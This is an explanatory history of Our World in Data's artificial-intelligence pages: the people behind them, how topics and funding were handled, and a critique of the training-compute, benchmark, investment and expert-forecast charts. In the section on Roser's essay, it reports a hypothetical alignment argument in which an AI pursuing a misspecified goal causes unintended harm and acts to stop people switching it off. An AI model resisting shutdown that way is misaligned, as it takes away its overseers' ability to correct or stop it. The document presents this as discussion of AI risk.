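# Our World in Data's Coverage of Artificial Intelligence: Its History and the People Who Made It

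## The publication and the people behind its AI pages

Our World in Data is a free online publication that presents research and data on large global problems such as poverty, disease, hunger, climate change and war. Researchers at the University of Oxford contribute the content, and a charity, the Global Change Data Lab, owns and runs the website. In late 2022 the publication began covering artificial intelligence (AI) with one new page, 29 charts and five articles. This was a small addition. Edouard Mathieu, who manages the research and data work, said the publication had about 3,500 charts in total when he answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023. Five people are named as contributors to the AI coverage: the publication's founder Max Roser, Charlie Giattino, Mathieu, Julia Broden and Veronika Samborska.

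### From a book plan to an institution

In a history published on its own site, Roser described how Our World in Data began (Our World in Data, 2019). In 2011, while working in Brazil, he started collecting data and research for a book on the world's big problems. Early the next year he moved to Oxford to study income inequality with the economist Tony Atkinson. The book became a website partly because Atkinson had found a typo in a table in one of his own printed books and was bothered that he couldn't correct it as he could have online. Roser built the first versions on nights and weekends and paid for them by guiding bicycle tours.

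Accounts date the launch to either 2013 or 2014, and both have a basis. In the summer of 2013, Roser put a first version online behind a password and showed it to a few friends; it had 202 visitors in its first year. He opened the site to the public in May 2014. A first grant at the end of that year paid for part-time help. In 2015, the web developer Zdenek Hynek built the first version of Grapher, the software that draws the site's interactive charts. Before that, Roser coded each chart by hand.

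The present legal structure dates from 2018. Charles Godfray, the director of the Oxford Martin School, where the research team was based, suggested that the developers' work should have its own base, so the team set up a non-profit, the Global Change Data Lab. According to Our World in Data's *Board of Trustees* page, the Oxford researchers are the scientific contributors, while the charity owns, publishes and maintains the website and the data tools. Roser directs the Oxford Martin Programme on Global Development and is also executive co-director of the charity, alongside the economist Esteban Ortiz-Ospina.

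The division by type of work matters more day to day. Our World in Data's team page in November 2026 listed 25 people: seven in the leadership group (one of them Roser's assistant), seven in data and research, eight in product, design and engineering, and three in operations. Researchers and writers choose what to explain and write the text. Data scientists find the figures, check them and put them in a common format. Engineers and designers maintain Grapher, the database and the site.

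Our World in Data takes most of its data, including most of its AI data, from other institutions. For example, *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) adapts figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before publishing a chart, Our World in Data may standardise the names of countries and regions, convert units, calculate derived figures such as amounts per person, and rewrite the description of what the numbers measure. It publishes the code for these steps, so readers can trace a number back to its source.

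### What the pandemic changed

Before 2020 the staff updated most charts by hand, usually once a year. The team had eight people at the start of 2020, according to Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao in *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source* (2024). Some accounts give six, which is the number in a February 2020 team photograph that was missing two colleagues. In late February nearly the whole team turned to COVID-19. Grapher could not yet handle daily figures, so two engineers, Breck Yunits and Daniel Gavrilov, overhauled it.

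Mathieu arrived in March 2020 to manage the collection of testing data, which eventually covered more than 130 countries and territories. Towards the end of the year he persuaded his colleagues to count vaccinations too, because none of the international health institutions they contacted planned to do so. The vaccination dataset grew to cover 210 countries and territories. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Edouard Mathieu on Our World in Data* (2022), he recalled that early on he entered a French vaccination figure by hand from a minister's tweet, and wrote scripts that opened a simulated browser to read one number off a government dashboard. The scripts failed whenever somebody moved the number. By the time of the interview, the collection was almost entirely automatic.

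The team had grown to about twenty people by late 2021, and to thirty by September 2024. By the end of the pandemic, it also had automated routines for data that changes often. This probably made AI easier to cover than it would have been in 2019, because new AI systems appear far too often for a yearly manual update.

### Terms used on the AI pages

A *topic page* on Our World in Data collects the site's charts, articles and short summaries on one subject. The AI topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a short introduction, followed by key charts, data insights and articles.

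A *data insight* is a short post built around one chart. In one from 14 May 2025, Our World in Data (2025) reported that the best AI systems could then complete tasks that take people 20 minutes or more, such as fixing bugs in code, with an 80% success rate. It added that it was unclear how far the result generalised.

*Training computation* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system, that is, into adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on examples. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The counts are enormous, so the charts use the petaFLOP, a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) operations. For language models a common rule of thumb gives a sense of scale:

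training computation ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of the training text. A fairly small model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 120,000 petaFLOP. FLOP is a total number of operations and is easy to confuse with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

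Many of the figures on training computation come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a dataset of AI models. These figures measure what goes into a system and only indirectly indicate what it can do. To measure ability, researchers score AI systems on standard tests called *benchmarks* and sometimes compare the results with human scores. ImageNet, for instance, tests whether a system can name what is in a photograph.

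Mathieu had doubts about how well any of these would serve ordinary readers. In the Hear This Idea interview, released in October 2022 while the AI page was in preparation, he praised Epoch's data as badly needed, but said that for somebody new to AI "it's actually quite a terrible chart to show people". He thought simpler measures, such as the number of papers at AI conferences, revealed too little, and that a single benchmark gave only part of the answer. He wanted a combined yearly score across conversation, games and school mathematics, but admitted that this was almost impossible to produce.

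### Who did what

Roser wrote the essays, including *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (December 2022), which argues that the public should not leave decisions about AI to a few technology firms, and *AI timelines* (2023), on when experts expect AI to match human abilities. He came to the subject as an economist of poverty and inequality. He is still the publication's editor and is also Professor of Practice in Global Data Analytics at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

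According to Our World in Data's team page from about 2023, Giattino had previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and at AI Impacts, a non-profit that studies how AI may develop. He has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from Duke University. For the AI coverage, he prepared the data from expert surveys, one of which he had co-written, and kept the chart of training computation up to date.

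Giattino joined in 2020 and wrote that year about excess deaths in the pandemic and about working hours. He later moved from research to the operations team, and then to communications. Our World in Data's list of his writing begins with research articles and by 2025 includes pieces on how journalists use the site. The only item on AI is the AI topic page. He was still on staff as Communications & Outreach Manager in January 2026, but by November Our World in Data listed him among its former team members, with the dates 2020 to 2026.

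Mathieu mostly directed the work. He had been a data scientist in two of Oxford's health departments before he joined as Head of Data, and he led the COVID-19 work for its first two years. In 2023 he became Head of Data and Research and began managing the researchers and writers as well as the data scientists. He still holds that post and now also runs communications, which Giattino led until leaving.

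Broden was a data analyst at Our World in Data in 2022. The only detail about her work in the November 2026 list of former members is that she helped with the page on artificial intelligence. The team built the page in 2022, so she contributed to its first version.

Samborska joined in 2023, after that version came out, with a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Oxford and experience on the data journalism team of the *Financial Times*. Our World in Data also credits her on topic pages about wildfires, urbanisation, cardiovascular disease, terrorism, tourism and oil spills. In January 2025 she wrote the only major AI article added to the page since the first five. She left in 2026.

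Three of the five have therefore left. None of the 25 entries on the November 2026 team page mentions AI as a field the person covers, though some mention poverty, democracy or the environment. Several of the data scientists do have a background in machine learning, including Lucas Rodés-Guirao, who was a deep learning researcher in Tokyo. But Mathieu and Roser seem to be responsible for the subject, and both also have to look after the rest of the publication.

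### A byline that moved

The topic page now lists its authors as Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser, and its year as 2023. Older citations give the same names and year but order the names differently. Each chart on the site has its own page with a suggested citation, and archived copies of these pages show roughly when the order changed. A chart page by Giattino and colleagues listed Giattino first in November 2025 and still did on 17 April 2026. By 7 July 2026, the citation for the chart page *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) listed Mathieu first.

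Giattino left in the same year, and Our World in Data most likely changed the order to move up the person now responsible for the page. If so, the order is poor evidence of who did most of the original work. Giattino and Samborska both remain in the byline even though they have left. The four names cannot be the 2022 team, because Samborska had not yet joined and Broden, who helped build the page, is missing from all of these citations.

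Mathieu dated the publication of the page, the charts and the articles to late 2022, but the list of Giattino's writing dates the topic page to 21 September 2023. The "2023" in the citation probably refers to a revised version from that day. The citation year has not changed since, although the charts have. *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, a chart page by Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues (2023), uses Microsoft figures for the first quarter of 2026, but its suggested citation still places it in a publication from 2023.

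## Why a development-data publication took up AI

### Three tests for a topic

In *AMA*, a June 2023 "ask me anything" session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mathieu (2023) explained how Our World in Data chooses what to cover. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, often comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Mathieu said his team broadly does the same, but with its own versions of these criteria.

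Importance keeps roughly its usual meaning. A topic is important if it kills people, causes suffering, destabilises societies or could unlock progress. Tractability changes the most. Effective altruists use it to mean how much extra effort would help, whereas Mathieu asks whether there is enough reliable, up-to-date data to cover the topic. Neglectedness normally means that few people and little money go to a problem. Mathieu instead asks whether other outlets already explain the topic accurately, whether people are confused about it, and whether good data is going unused because nobody has presented it well. A topic must be important and have good data to qualify, and neglectedness then moves it up a very long wishlist.

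By 2022 AI had done some harm, but far less than malaria or air pollution. The case for its importance rested mainly on what it might do later, which could have counted against it. When a reader asked about the welfare of wild animals, Mathieu replied that there was no consensus that this was one of the world's largest problems, though he could imagine covering it one day as an interesting idea. There was no public consensus about AI in 2022 either, but the team seems to have given more weight to what AI researchers believed. By June 2023 Mathieu said the team was even more convinced than at the launch that AI was one of the largest problems.

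It was less clear that AI met the data test. Researchers had counted papers, investment and training computation, which show how fast the field was growing. But there was almost no comparable data on the harm AI did, and there could be none on a catastrophe that had not happened. This makes AI an unusual topic for Our World in Data, whose charts on poverty, for example, measure poverty directly.

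Newspapers already wrote a lot about AI, so it was neglected only in Mathieu's sense that good data existed but few people outside the field had seen it. He was pleased that the new page gave Epoch's figures a wider audience. The team was already preparing the page in October 2022, before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November, so the choice was not a response to the excitement over ChatGPT.

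These explanations all came afterwards. Our World in Data's article on how it chooses topics, by the researcher Bastian Herre, also came later, on 27 February 2023. Mathieu said the team follows no fixed framework or list. AI fits the tests for choosing topics fairly well, but that doesn't show whether anyone applied them to AI in 2022.

### A precedent, and a longer timeline

AI also had to fit the publication's focus on long-term change. In an older post about its purpose, Our World in Data contrasted the news, which follows events, with its own work on slow but lasting developments such as the fall in extreme poverty. AI in 2022 looked more like news. Roser dealt with this by placing AI in a much longer history, and he had taken a similar approach earlier that year.

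Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022), which Roser wrote, came out on 15 March, nine months before his main essay on AI. It introduces longtermism, the view that future people matter morally as much as people alive today. Roser illustrates how many of them there could be with a simple scenario. Suppose humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which leaves 800,000 years, with a stable population of 11 billion and lives of 88 years:

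(800,000 ÷ 88) × 11 billion ≈ 100 trillion future births

He stresses that this is an illustration, not a forecast. A catastrophe that ended human history would prevent all of those lives, so he thinks reducing such risks is among the most important tasks of our time. Besides nuclear weapons, he worries greatly about AI and pandemics, especially those from engineered pathogens. He calls work on these risks extremely neglected and recommends it as a career. These points already outline much of the December essay on AI.

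The article gave the team some practice with a subject that had no time-series data. Mathieu later said that regular readers could have seen both longtermism and AI as outside the usual coverage, but that neither drew a negative reaction.

Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) links AI to the history of technology. The page is dated 22 February 2023, although Mathieu counted it among the AI articles of late 2022. Roser built it around one large drawing of a timeline, which begins as a spiral with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago. Each turn covers 200,000 years, and the control of fire comes after twelve turns. Roser unrolls the spiral into a line for the last 12,000 years to fit in farming, writing and the wheel, and he stretches the line again from 1800. An appendix shows the same history on an even scale, with nearly everything in a sliver at the right.

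Roser draws two trends from this. Technology now changes within a lifetime, with only 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. It has also become more powerful, for good (the smallpox vaccine) and for ill (nuclear weapons). He argues that AI could continue both trends by speeding up innovation itself. Human intelligence has driven innovation until now, so if machines supplied more intelligence, changes that now take decades might take a year or less.

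The drawing is a good reminder of how recent most familiar technology is. It is weaker evidence of the rate of technological change, because Roser chose which inventions to include, and people more readily remember the telephone and the smartphone as separate inventions than two improvements to a stone axe. The argument about AI depends on whether AI can do the work of researchers, which the timeline can't show. Still, the long view makes AI look like a natural subject for a site about how living conditions change over centuries.

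### Roser's argument for paying attention

Our World in Data published *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* on 15 December 2022. Roser opens by claiming that a few entrepreneurs and engineers are deciding how AI will change everyone's lives. He doesn't measure how concentrated these decisions are. He also leaves out the lawmakers who were already working on AI; the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

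Roser gives three reasons why people find it hard to take a world transformed by AI seriously. They underestimate how quickly technology can change things. They first saw intelligent machines in films, so the idea seems as fictional as vampires and zombies. And they fail to see how large the changes could be, because a very different future is hard to picture. In an endnote he adds that any specific scenario requires many assumptions about the rest of the world, which makes it sound contrived.

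Roser offers two concepts to help readers picture it. The first, *human-level AI*, could carry out the same range of intellectual tasks as people. Researchers typically define this as the ability to do 90% or 99% of economically relevant tasks, though a less demanding definition includes only tasks a person can do remotely on a computer. The comparison with people is easy to grasp, but Roser thinks it is misleading. Computers already had far more memory and speed than people, so a machine that matched people at everything would far surpass them at many things. Machines also fail in ways people don't, and his example is an AI-generated picture of a horse with five legs.

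*Transformative AI* is defined only by its effect on the world, not by comparison with people. The effect must be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Roser cites a numerical version from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which AI raises world economic growth to 20–30% a year. At those rates the economy would double every 2.6 to 3.8 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is closer to recent growth.

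Roser argues that human-level AI would certainly be transformative, but that transformative AI might not resemble a human mind. Readers who doubt that machines will think as people do can therefore still expect enormous changes.

He writes that AI had already caused harm. In the Netherlands, for example, the authorities used an AI system that wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. He adds that more powerful systems could put large numbers of people out of work, concentrate wealth and power, or help autocrats watch everyone. He also lists possible benefits, including cleaner energy, better healthcare and an end to some unpleasant work. He gives no probabilities for any of these outcomes.

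The harm he spends most time on is the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of making a powerful AI system pursue what people want and keeping it under human control. Roser's argument doesn't need the machine to become conscious or malicious:

1. People give a powerful system a goal, perhaps a very good one.
2. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the goal leaves things out.
3. The system pursues the goal as stated and causes harm that nobody intended.
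4. People try to switch it off. It cannot reach its goal once it is off, so it acts to prevent this.

Researchers disagree mostly about the last two steps, which require a system that pursues one goal consistently across many situations, understands its own position, and is capable enough to resist. Roser is mostly cautious in the essay, but here he writes that the AI "will" try to ensure that nobody switches it off. He points to a long history of concern, including warnings from the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1950 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. He doesn't present the opposing case, and the books and articles he recommends on the worst risks share his concern.

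### The spending comparison

Roser supports his claim that safety work is neglected with one calculation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on the alignment problem in 2020. Corporate investment in AI that year was $153 billion, which Our World in Data describes as more than 2,000 times larger. The division gives:

$153 billion ÷ $50 million = 3,060

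$153 billion ÷ $10 million = 15,300

"More than 2,000" is correct, but it understates the gap even at the top of Ord's range. The ratio would be exactly 2,000 if alignment spending were $76.5 million.

The figures behind this comparison are rough. Ord's range comes from a footnote in his book *The Precipice*, where he projected it forward from someone else's estimate for 2017. Nobody had added up actual spending for 2020. His range also covers research on a single problem, while the other sum covers all the money companies invested in AI. A comparison with spending on AI research alone would give a smaller ratio. Still, the gap is so large that these problems hardly threaten the conclusion. Even if Ord's upper figure were ten times too low, investment would be about 300 times larger.

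The ratio does not show how much alignment work would be enough. Roser concludes from the gap that safety work does not get the resources it needs, and he asks for public funding and encourages readers to consider a career in the field. Here the essay shifts from explaining to advocating. The definitions and the Dutch case are informative whatever readers think should be done, but the call for money and careers depends on Roser's judgement that the risk is large and that more work would reduce it.

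Roser is open about this and writes in the first person. It also fits the publication's mission, which Our World in Data's *Frequently asked questions* says includes driving informed action against the world's biggest problems. It fits less easily with Mathieu's 2023 statement to readers that the team had no plans to publish its own forecasts, partly because people come to the site for a synthesis of existing knowledge and not for the team's speculation. The essay is consistent with that position only because Roser relies on other people's forecasts, including the expert surveys he covered in a companion article.

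### Did funders shape the choice?

Several organisations that worry about AI have given money to Our World in Data, or tried to. One reader asked Mathieu whether a grant from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on long-term risks, was connected to the articles on longtermism that followed. Mathieu answered that the grant dated from 2020, came without restrictions, and paid for product development across the site. He said the longtermism article appeared about two years later and had nothing to do with the grant.

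The next offer came in July 2022, while the AI work was taking shape. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered $7.5 million. According to Bloomberg News, the money was for tracking living standards, the effects of COVID-19 and other trends relevant to humanity's long-term prospects. Our World in Data turned it down after starting due diligence checks and would not say why. FTX collapsed that November. Since the money was refused, it cannot have paid for the AI page. The refusal is weak evidence of editorial independence, because the team may have been worried about the donor's finances rather than its influence.

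Two grants came too late to affect the decision to cover AI, though they could affect how well the team maintains that coverage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a 2024 grant of $300,000 for general support from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. A committee that includes Tallinn picks the recipients and doesn't take applications, and many of the other recipients work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, reportedly followed in July 2025 with $3 million over three years.

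Our World in Data accepts some restricted grants, which pay for work on a named subject. Mathieu's examples included COVID-19, global health and democracy, but not AI. He said such funders never review the work or decide what the data should show. They can still affect which subjects get staff time, though the publication says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it applies only for grants on topics it already wants to cover and has the expertise for. Under that policy, a funder would only speed up work the team already had in mind.

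Funders could also have influenced Our World in Data's coverage without giving it money. Open Philanthropy had supported Epoch AI since June 2022, according to grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*, and later added $188,558 under its programme on risks from advanced AI. A subject needs good data to qualify for coverage, so a funder that pays for a dataset makes the subject easier to cover. This kind of funding is ordinary in research, and health charities do the same for disease statistics. It probably did more to make the AI page possible than any grant to Our World in Data.

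The ideas came from the same circle. Roser took his description of transformative AI from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked. Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, commented on a draft of the longtermism article. In the same session, Mathieu praised how effective altruists reason but called their indifference to public image deeply wrong.

He also conceded part of the reader's point. He said Longview gave money because it saw a charity that cared about humanity's long-term flourishing, and the charity wrote about longtermism because it did care about that. He called the funding and the writing "not entirely disconnected from a sociological point of view", but insisted that the money and the editorial decisions were separate. Shared concern seems the most likely explanation for the AI coverage as well, since Roser had named AI as one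 of his greatest worries in March 2022, before the FTX offer and before Open Philanthropy's June support for Epoch.

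## How the first charts and articles were made and what they showed

### When the coverage came out

Our World in Data's topic page gives only two of the five articles a 2022 date, although Mathieu placed the whole launch in late 2022. The two are the history of AI (6 December) and Roser's essay on how AI is transforming the world (15 December). The articles on expert timelines (7 February), technology over the long run (22 February) and investment (29 March) are dated 2023. The page lists no other article from before 2025, so Mathieu's five must include these three.

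Roser clearly finished the timelines article before its February date. The article still includes his remark that the "time of writing" was November 2022, and another website republished it on 18 December. The February date probably marks a revised version.

The evidence that the investment article dates from 2022 is weaker. Its figures end in 2021, which fits either 2022 or 2023. One online bibliography lists it as Roser (2022), but the article's own suggested citation gives 2023. Mathieu's count is the strongest evidence for 2022, but he was recalling the launch six months later.

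The topic page dates from 2022. Roser directed readers to it in his history article of 6 December, and Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2023) mentions AI among the subjects of the nearly 100 articles and topic pages the team updated or published in 2022.

The charts therefore describe AI as it was when ChatGPT was released. The text was already becoming outdated. A week after the release, Roser wrote that AI systems were "not yet able to produce long, coherent texts".

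### Training computation

Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) starts with Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse built by Claude Shannon in 1950 that could find its way out of a maze and remember the route. It ends with image generators such as DALL-E and with PaLM, a Google language model that could explain jokes. Nine AI-generated pictures show the change since 2014, from a blurry grey face to a dog on a throne guarded by tiger soldiers. These examples are vivid but selective. The jokes, for instance, come from Google's own paper on PaLM, and readers can't tell how often the model explained a joke incorrectly.

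The chart of training computation covers the same history with numbers. Phillips Library's *History of AI*, a university library guide, credits the chart to Giattino, Mathieu and Roser. They used a dataset from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimates the computation used to train 123 milestone systems. Several of the researchers who compiled the dataset went on to work at Epoch AI.

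Each circle on the chart is one AI system, placed horizontally by date and vertically by the amount of computation used to train it. The vertical scale is logarithmic, and each grid line stands for 100 times as much computation as the one below. On an ordinary scale, PaLM would be at the top and almost every earlier system would be crowded along the bottom. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and a steeper line means faster doubling.

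The line bends upwards around 2010. Before then, training computation doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Training computation took about 11 years to rise by one grid line at the old rate, and a little over three years at the new one.

Roser illustrates the increase with two systems. AlexNet, which recognised images, took 470 petaFLOP to train and had the largest training computation of any system up to 2012. PaLM took 2.5 billion petaFLOP ten years later. The doubling time follows from these figures:

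2,500,000,000 ÷ 470 ≈ 5.3 million

log<sub>2</sub>(5.3 million) ≈ 22.3 doublings

120 months ÷ 22.3 ≈ 5.4 months per doubling

In the endnote to this calculation, Roser gives PaLM's training computation as 2.7 billion petaFLOP but then divides 2.5 billion by 470. The larger figure would make the ratio 5.7 million, so his claim of "more than 5 million" holds either way. The inconsistency was still there in a copy archived in March 2026.

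A more serious problem is that the article leaves out Sevilla and colleagues' finding that the largest systems had followed a separate trend since late 2015, when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, appeared. Large companies trained these systems with far bigger budgets, and the computation used to train them doubled only about every ten months. PaLM, which came out just after the paper, was one of these systems. Roser's comparison therefore combines steady growth with a one-off jump in spending.

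The difference matters for projections. Over ten years, computation grows about a million-fold (2<sup>20</sup>) if it doubles every six months, but only about 4,000-fold (2<sup>12</sup>) if it doubles every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues were not sure which rate was the better guide. They had data on only 16 very large systems, thought the slower growth might be noise, and were not confident that these systems formed a separate group.

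Earlier estimates had varied even more. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, using 15 systems, found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. The 20-month figure for the first six decades is less certain than the long line of circles suggests, because Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from before 2010. Their range for the doubling time was 17 to 29 months.

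The chart's title includes the claim that AI systems have become more powerful as training computation has increased, but the chart measures only the computation. Readers have to judge how powerful the systems are from what they already know about them, such as that one is a maze-solving mouse and another is a program that writes. Roser names algorithms and training data as the other two main factors in AI progress. He adds in an endnote that the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling exponentially, so the chart leaves out some of the progress.

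Roser was more confident about the future in the main text than in his notes. In the main text he saw "no signs" of the trends reaching a limit soon, but in an endnote he cited an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that growth would eventually slow to the pace of Moore's law, most likely in the early 2030s. In another note he put the cost of training PaLM at $9–23 million. Sevilla and colleagues mentioned a 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, who thought that the rate of growth could not be sustained because of cost, hardware shortages and engineering difficulties. Roser didn't discuss that view.

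### Scores against people

Roser used test scores to show what AI systems could do. Freethink's republished copy of *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, which has slightly older wording, describes a chart covering five domains, from handwriting recognition to language understanding. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues drew the original figure for their 2021 paper, *Dynabench*.

The tests have different units and levels of difficulty, so Kiela and colleagues put them on a common scale. They set the first AI system's score on each test to −1 and the human score to 0. Roser's version runs from −100 instead, which gives this formula:

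scaled score = 100 × (AI score − human score) ÷ (human score − first AI score)

Suppose the first system got 60% of the answers right and people got 90%. A later system that gets 75% right has closed half the gap and scores −50. A system that gets 93% right scores +10, which is above the human line.

The scale makes it easy to see when AI passed people on each test, but it doesn't show how many percentage points AI had to gain. If the first system scored 85% and people scored 90%, an improvement of five percentage points closes the whole gap. If the first system scored 10% and people again scored 90%, the same improvement closes only a sixteenth of it. Scores above zero are even harder to compare. A perfect score would be +200 on the first test and +12.5 on the second.

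The date each test began also affects how fast progress appears. AI systems took more than a decade to approach human scores in handwriting and speech recognition but only a few years on newer tests, which looks like acceleration. Roser warns in an endnote that researchers could have begun testing language understanding much earlier, and that its line would then have risen much more slowly.

The chart's domain names are broader than the tests behind them. *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), Our World in Data's notes for a later version of the chart, uses MNIST to represent handwriting recognition. MNIST consists of single handwritten digits, so a system can beat people at it and still be unable to read handwritten text.

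Kiela and colleagues had drawn the figure to make nearly the opposite point, that tests were becoming obsolete so quickly because they measured language ability poorly. Their alternative was a website where people write examples to fool an AI system, other people check the examples, and researchers use them to test and train the next system.

They supported this with results from a task in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best systems got more than 90% right on the standard tests but no more than 50% on two sets of examples written to fool such systems. Random guessing would get about 33%. Some of the drop was inevitable given how the examples were written, but a system that understood the sentences as people do should not have dropped so far.

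Roser warned that AI was still much worse than people at some real-world tasks and could fail in surprising ways. A heading in Freethink's copy of the article describes the language and image recognition of AI systems as "now comparable" to that of humans. The current version on Our World in Data states only that these abilities developed very rapidly. It isn't clear whether Roser toned down the heading or Freethink added it.

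His use of the figure was typical. In a later post for the company Contextual AI, the figure's creators noted that leading scientists and publications had used it as a quick way to show accelerating progress. The figure shows that AI was improving quickly on these tests, but it is weak evidence that AI had reached human ability in the five domains.

### Investment

In *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, Roser argues that people should expect AI to keep improving, because it improved for decades with little money and few researchers and now has far more of both.

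His main chart shows that corporate investment was about 30 times larger in 2021 than in 2013, with most of the increase after 2018. According to the source line in *Annual global corporate investment in artificial intelligence, by type* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), the data came from the research firm NetBase Quid through Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field.

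The 30-fold figure is less certain than it looks. Quartz reported totals from the next edition of the AI Index: $276.1 billion in 2021 and $189.6 billion in 2022, the latter 13 times the total for 2013. These numbers imply:

$189.6 billion ÷ 13 ≈ $14.6 billion in 2013

$276.1 billion ÷ $14.6 billion ≈ 19

A 19-fold increase in eight years is still growth of about 44% a year, so Roser's general point holds. The two editions probably differ because the estimates were revised. Inflation can't explain the gap, since adjusting for it would push the newer figure below 19.

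The team debated at some length how to adjust the investment figures for inflation. Without an adjustment, a dollar invested in 2013 counts the same as one invested in 2021, even though the 2013 dollar bought more. Ideally, the team would have used an index of the prices of what AI companies buy, such as chips and engineers' work, but nobody had compiled one. They chose the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks what households pay for ordinary goods and services.

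Roser explains that the result measures what else investors could have bought with the money, not how much AI development it paid for. Using consumer prices hardly affects the main finding, because US consumer prices rose by only about 16% between 2013 and 2021. An index of AI prices could have changed the chart much more. Training an AI system of a given quality had become much cheaper, so the amount of AI that investors got for their money probably grew even faster than their spending.

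The definition of investment is a more serious problem. The total includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners and may not fund any research. The total also excludes what large technology companies spend on their own laboratories. The chart is therefore a better guide to commercial interest in AI than to the resources for developing it.

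An older copy of the Our World in Data article has four smaller charts on research and jobs, covering AI publications, conference attendance, demand for AI skills, and the specialities of computer science PhD students in the United States. Roser calls these trends similar to the trend in investment, but investment was growing much faster than the number of publications, which had doubled in about a decade, growing roughly 7% a year.

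Roser shows that the inputs grew, but he has no chart comparing them with the improvement they produced. This leaves a gap in the argument, because if each further improvement costs more than the last, a rapid rise in spending could produce only steady progress, or less.

### Expert timelines

Our World in Data introduced the timelines article with a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran between June and August 2022. Of the 4,271 AI experts they contacted, 738 (17%) replied and 356 (about 8%) gave usable answers about human-level AI. The researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told the experts to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether employers would adopt the machines.

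Half of the experts thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI before 2061, and 90% thought the chance would reach 50% within the next 100 years. The chart shows each expert as a separate line, which makes their disagreement easy to see. Some expected human-level AI within a few years, and a few thought it would never happen.

Drawing those lines took some calculation. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked everyone else for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The second group gave no year for the 50% chance, so Giattino estimated it from their answers.

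Roser added two older surveys, which brought the number of experts to 812. In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems would be able to do 99% of paid tasks at least as well as a typical person. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, mostly in autumn 2019. Across the three surveys, more than half of the experts thought there was at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point in the 2060s.

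The article also includes a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events and can track their accuracy. In November 2022, the 315 forecasters on this question gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In March of that year, the date had been 2058. They moved it 18 years earlier in about four months, after several AI systems did better than expected. This shows that they responded to evidence, but also that the earlier date had little support.

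Ajeya Cotra based her estimate on training computation instead of opinions. She estimated how many operations the human brain performs each second, and then how much computation it would take to train a system that could do the work of an educated person at a computer. She extended past trends to project when somebody could afford that computation. In 2020 her central estimate was 2050, with plausible scenarios from 2040 to 2090. In 2022 she moved her central estimate to 2040.

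One of Cotra's several hypotheses for the training requirement is that it equals all the computation a brain performs up to about age 32. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds:

10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP = 1 billion petaFLOP

PaLM had already used more than twice that, and it could not do everything an educated person does at a computer. Under this assumption about the brain, the hypothesis would have given too low an estimate for the methods of 2022. But the number of operations is very uncertain, so the example mostly shows how much the estimate depends on it. Cotra called the question "conceptually fraught and empirically murky". Her forecast also depends on the computation trend continuing, so it doesn't independently confirm Roser's other chart.

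The survey dates are very sensitive to wording. In an earlier edition of Grace's survey, published in 2018, most experts were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. On average they gave a 50% chance by 2061, the same year as the median in 2022. A small group was instead asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their average was 2138.

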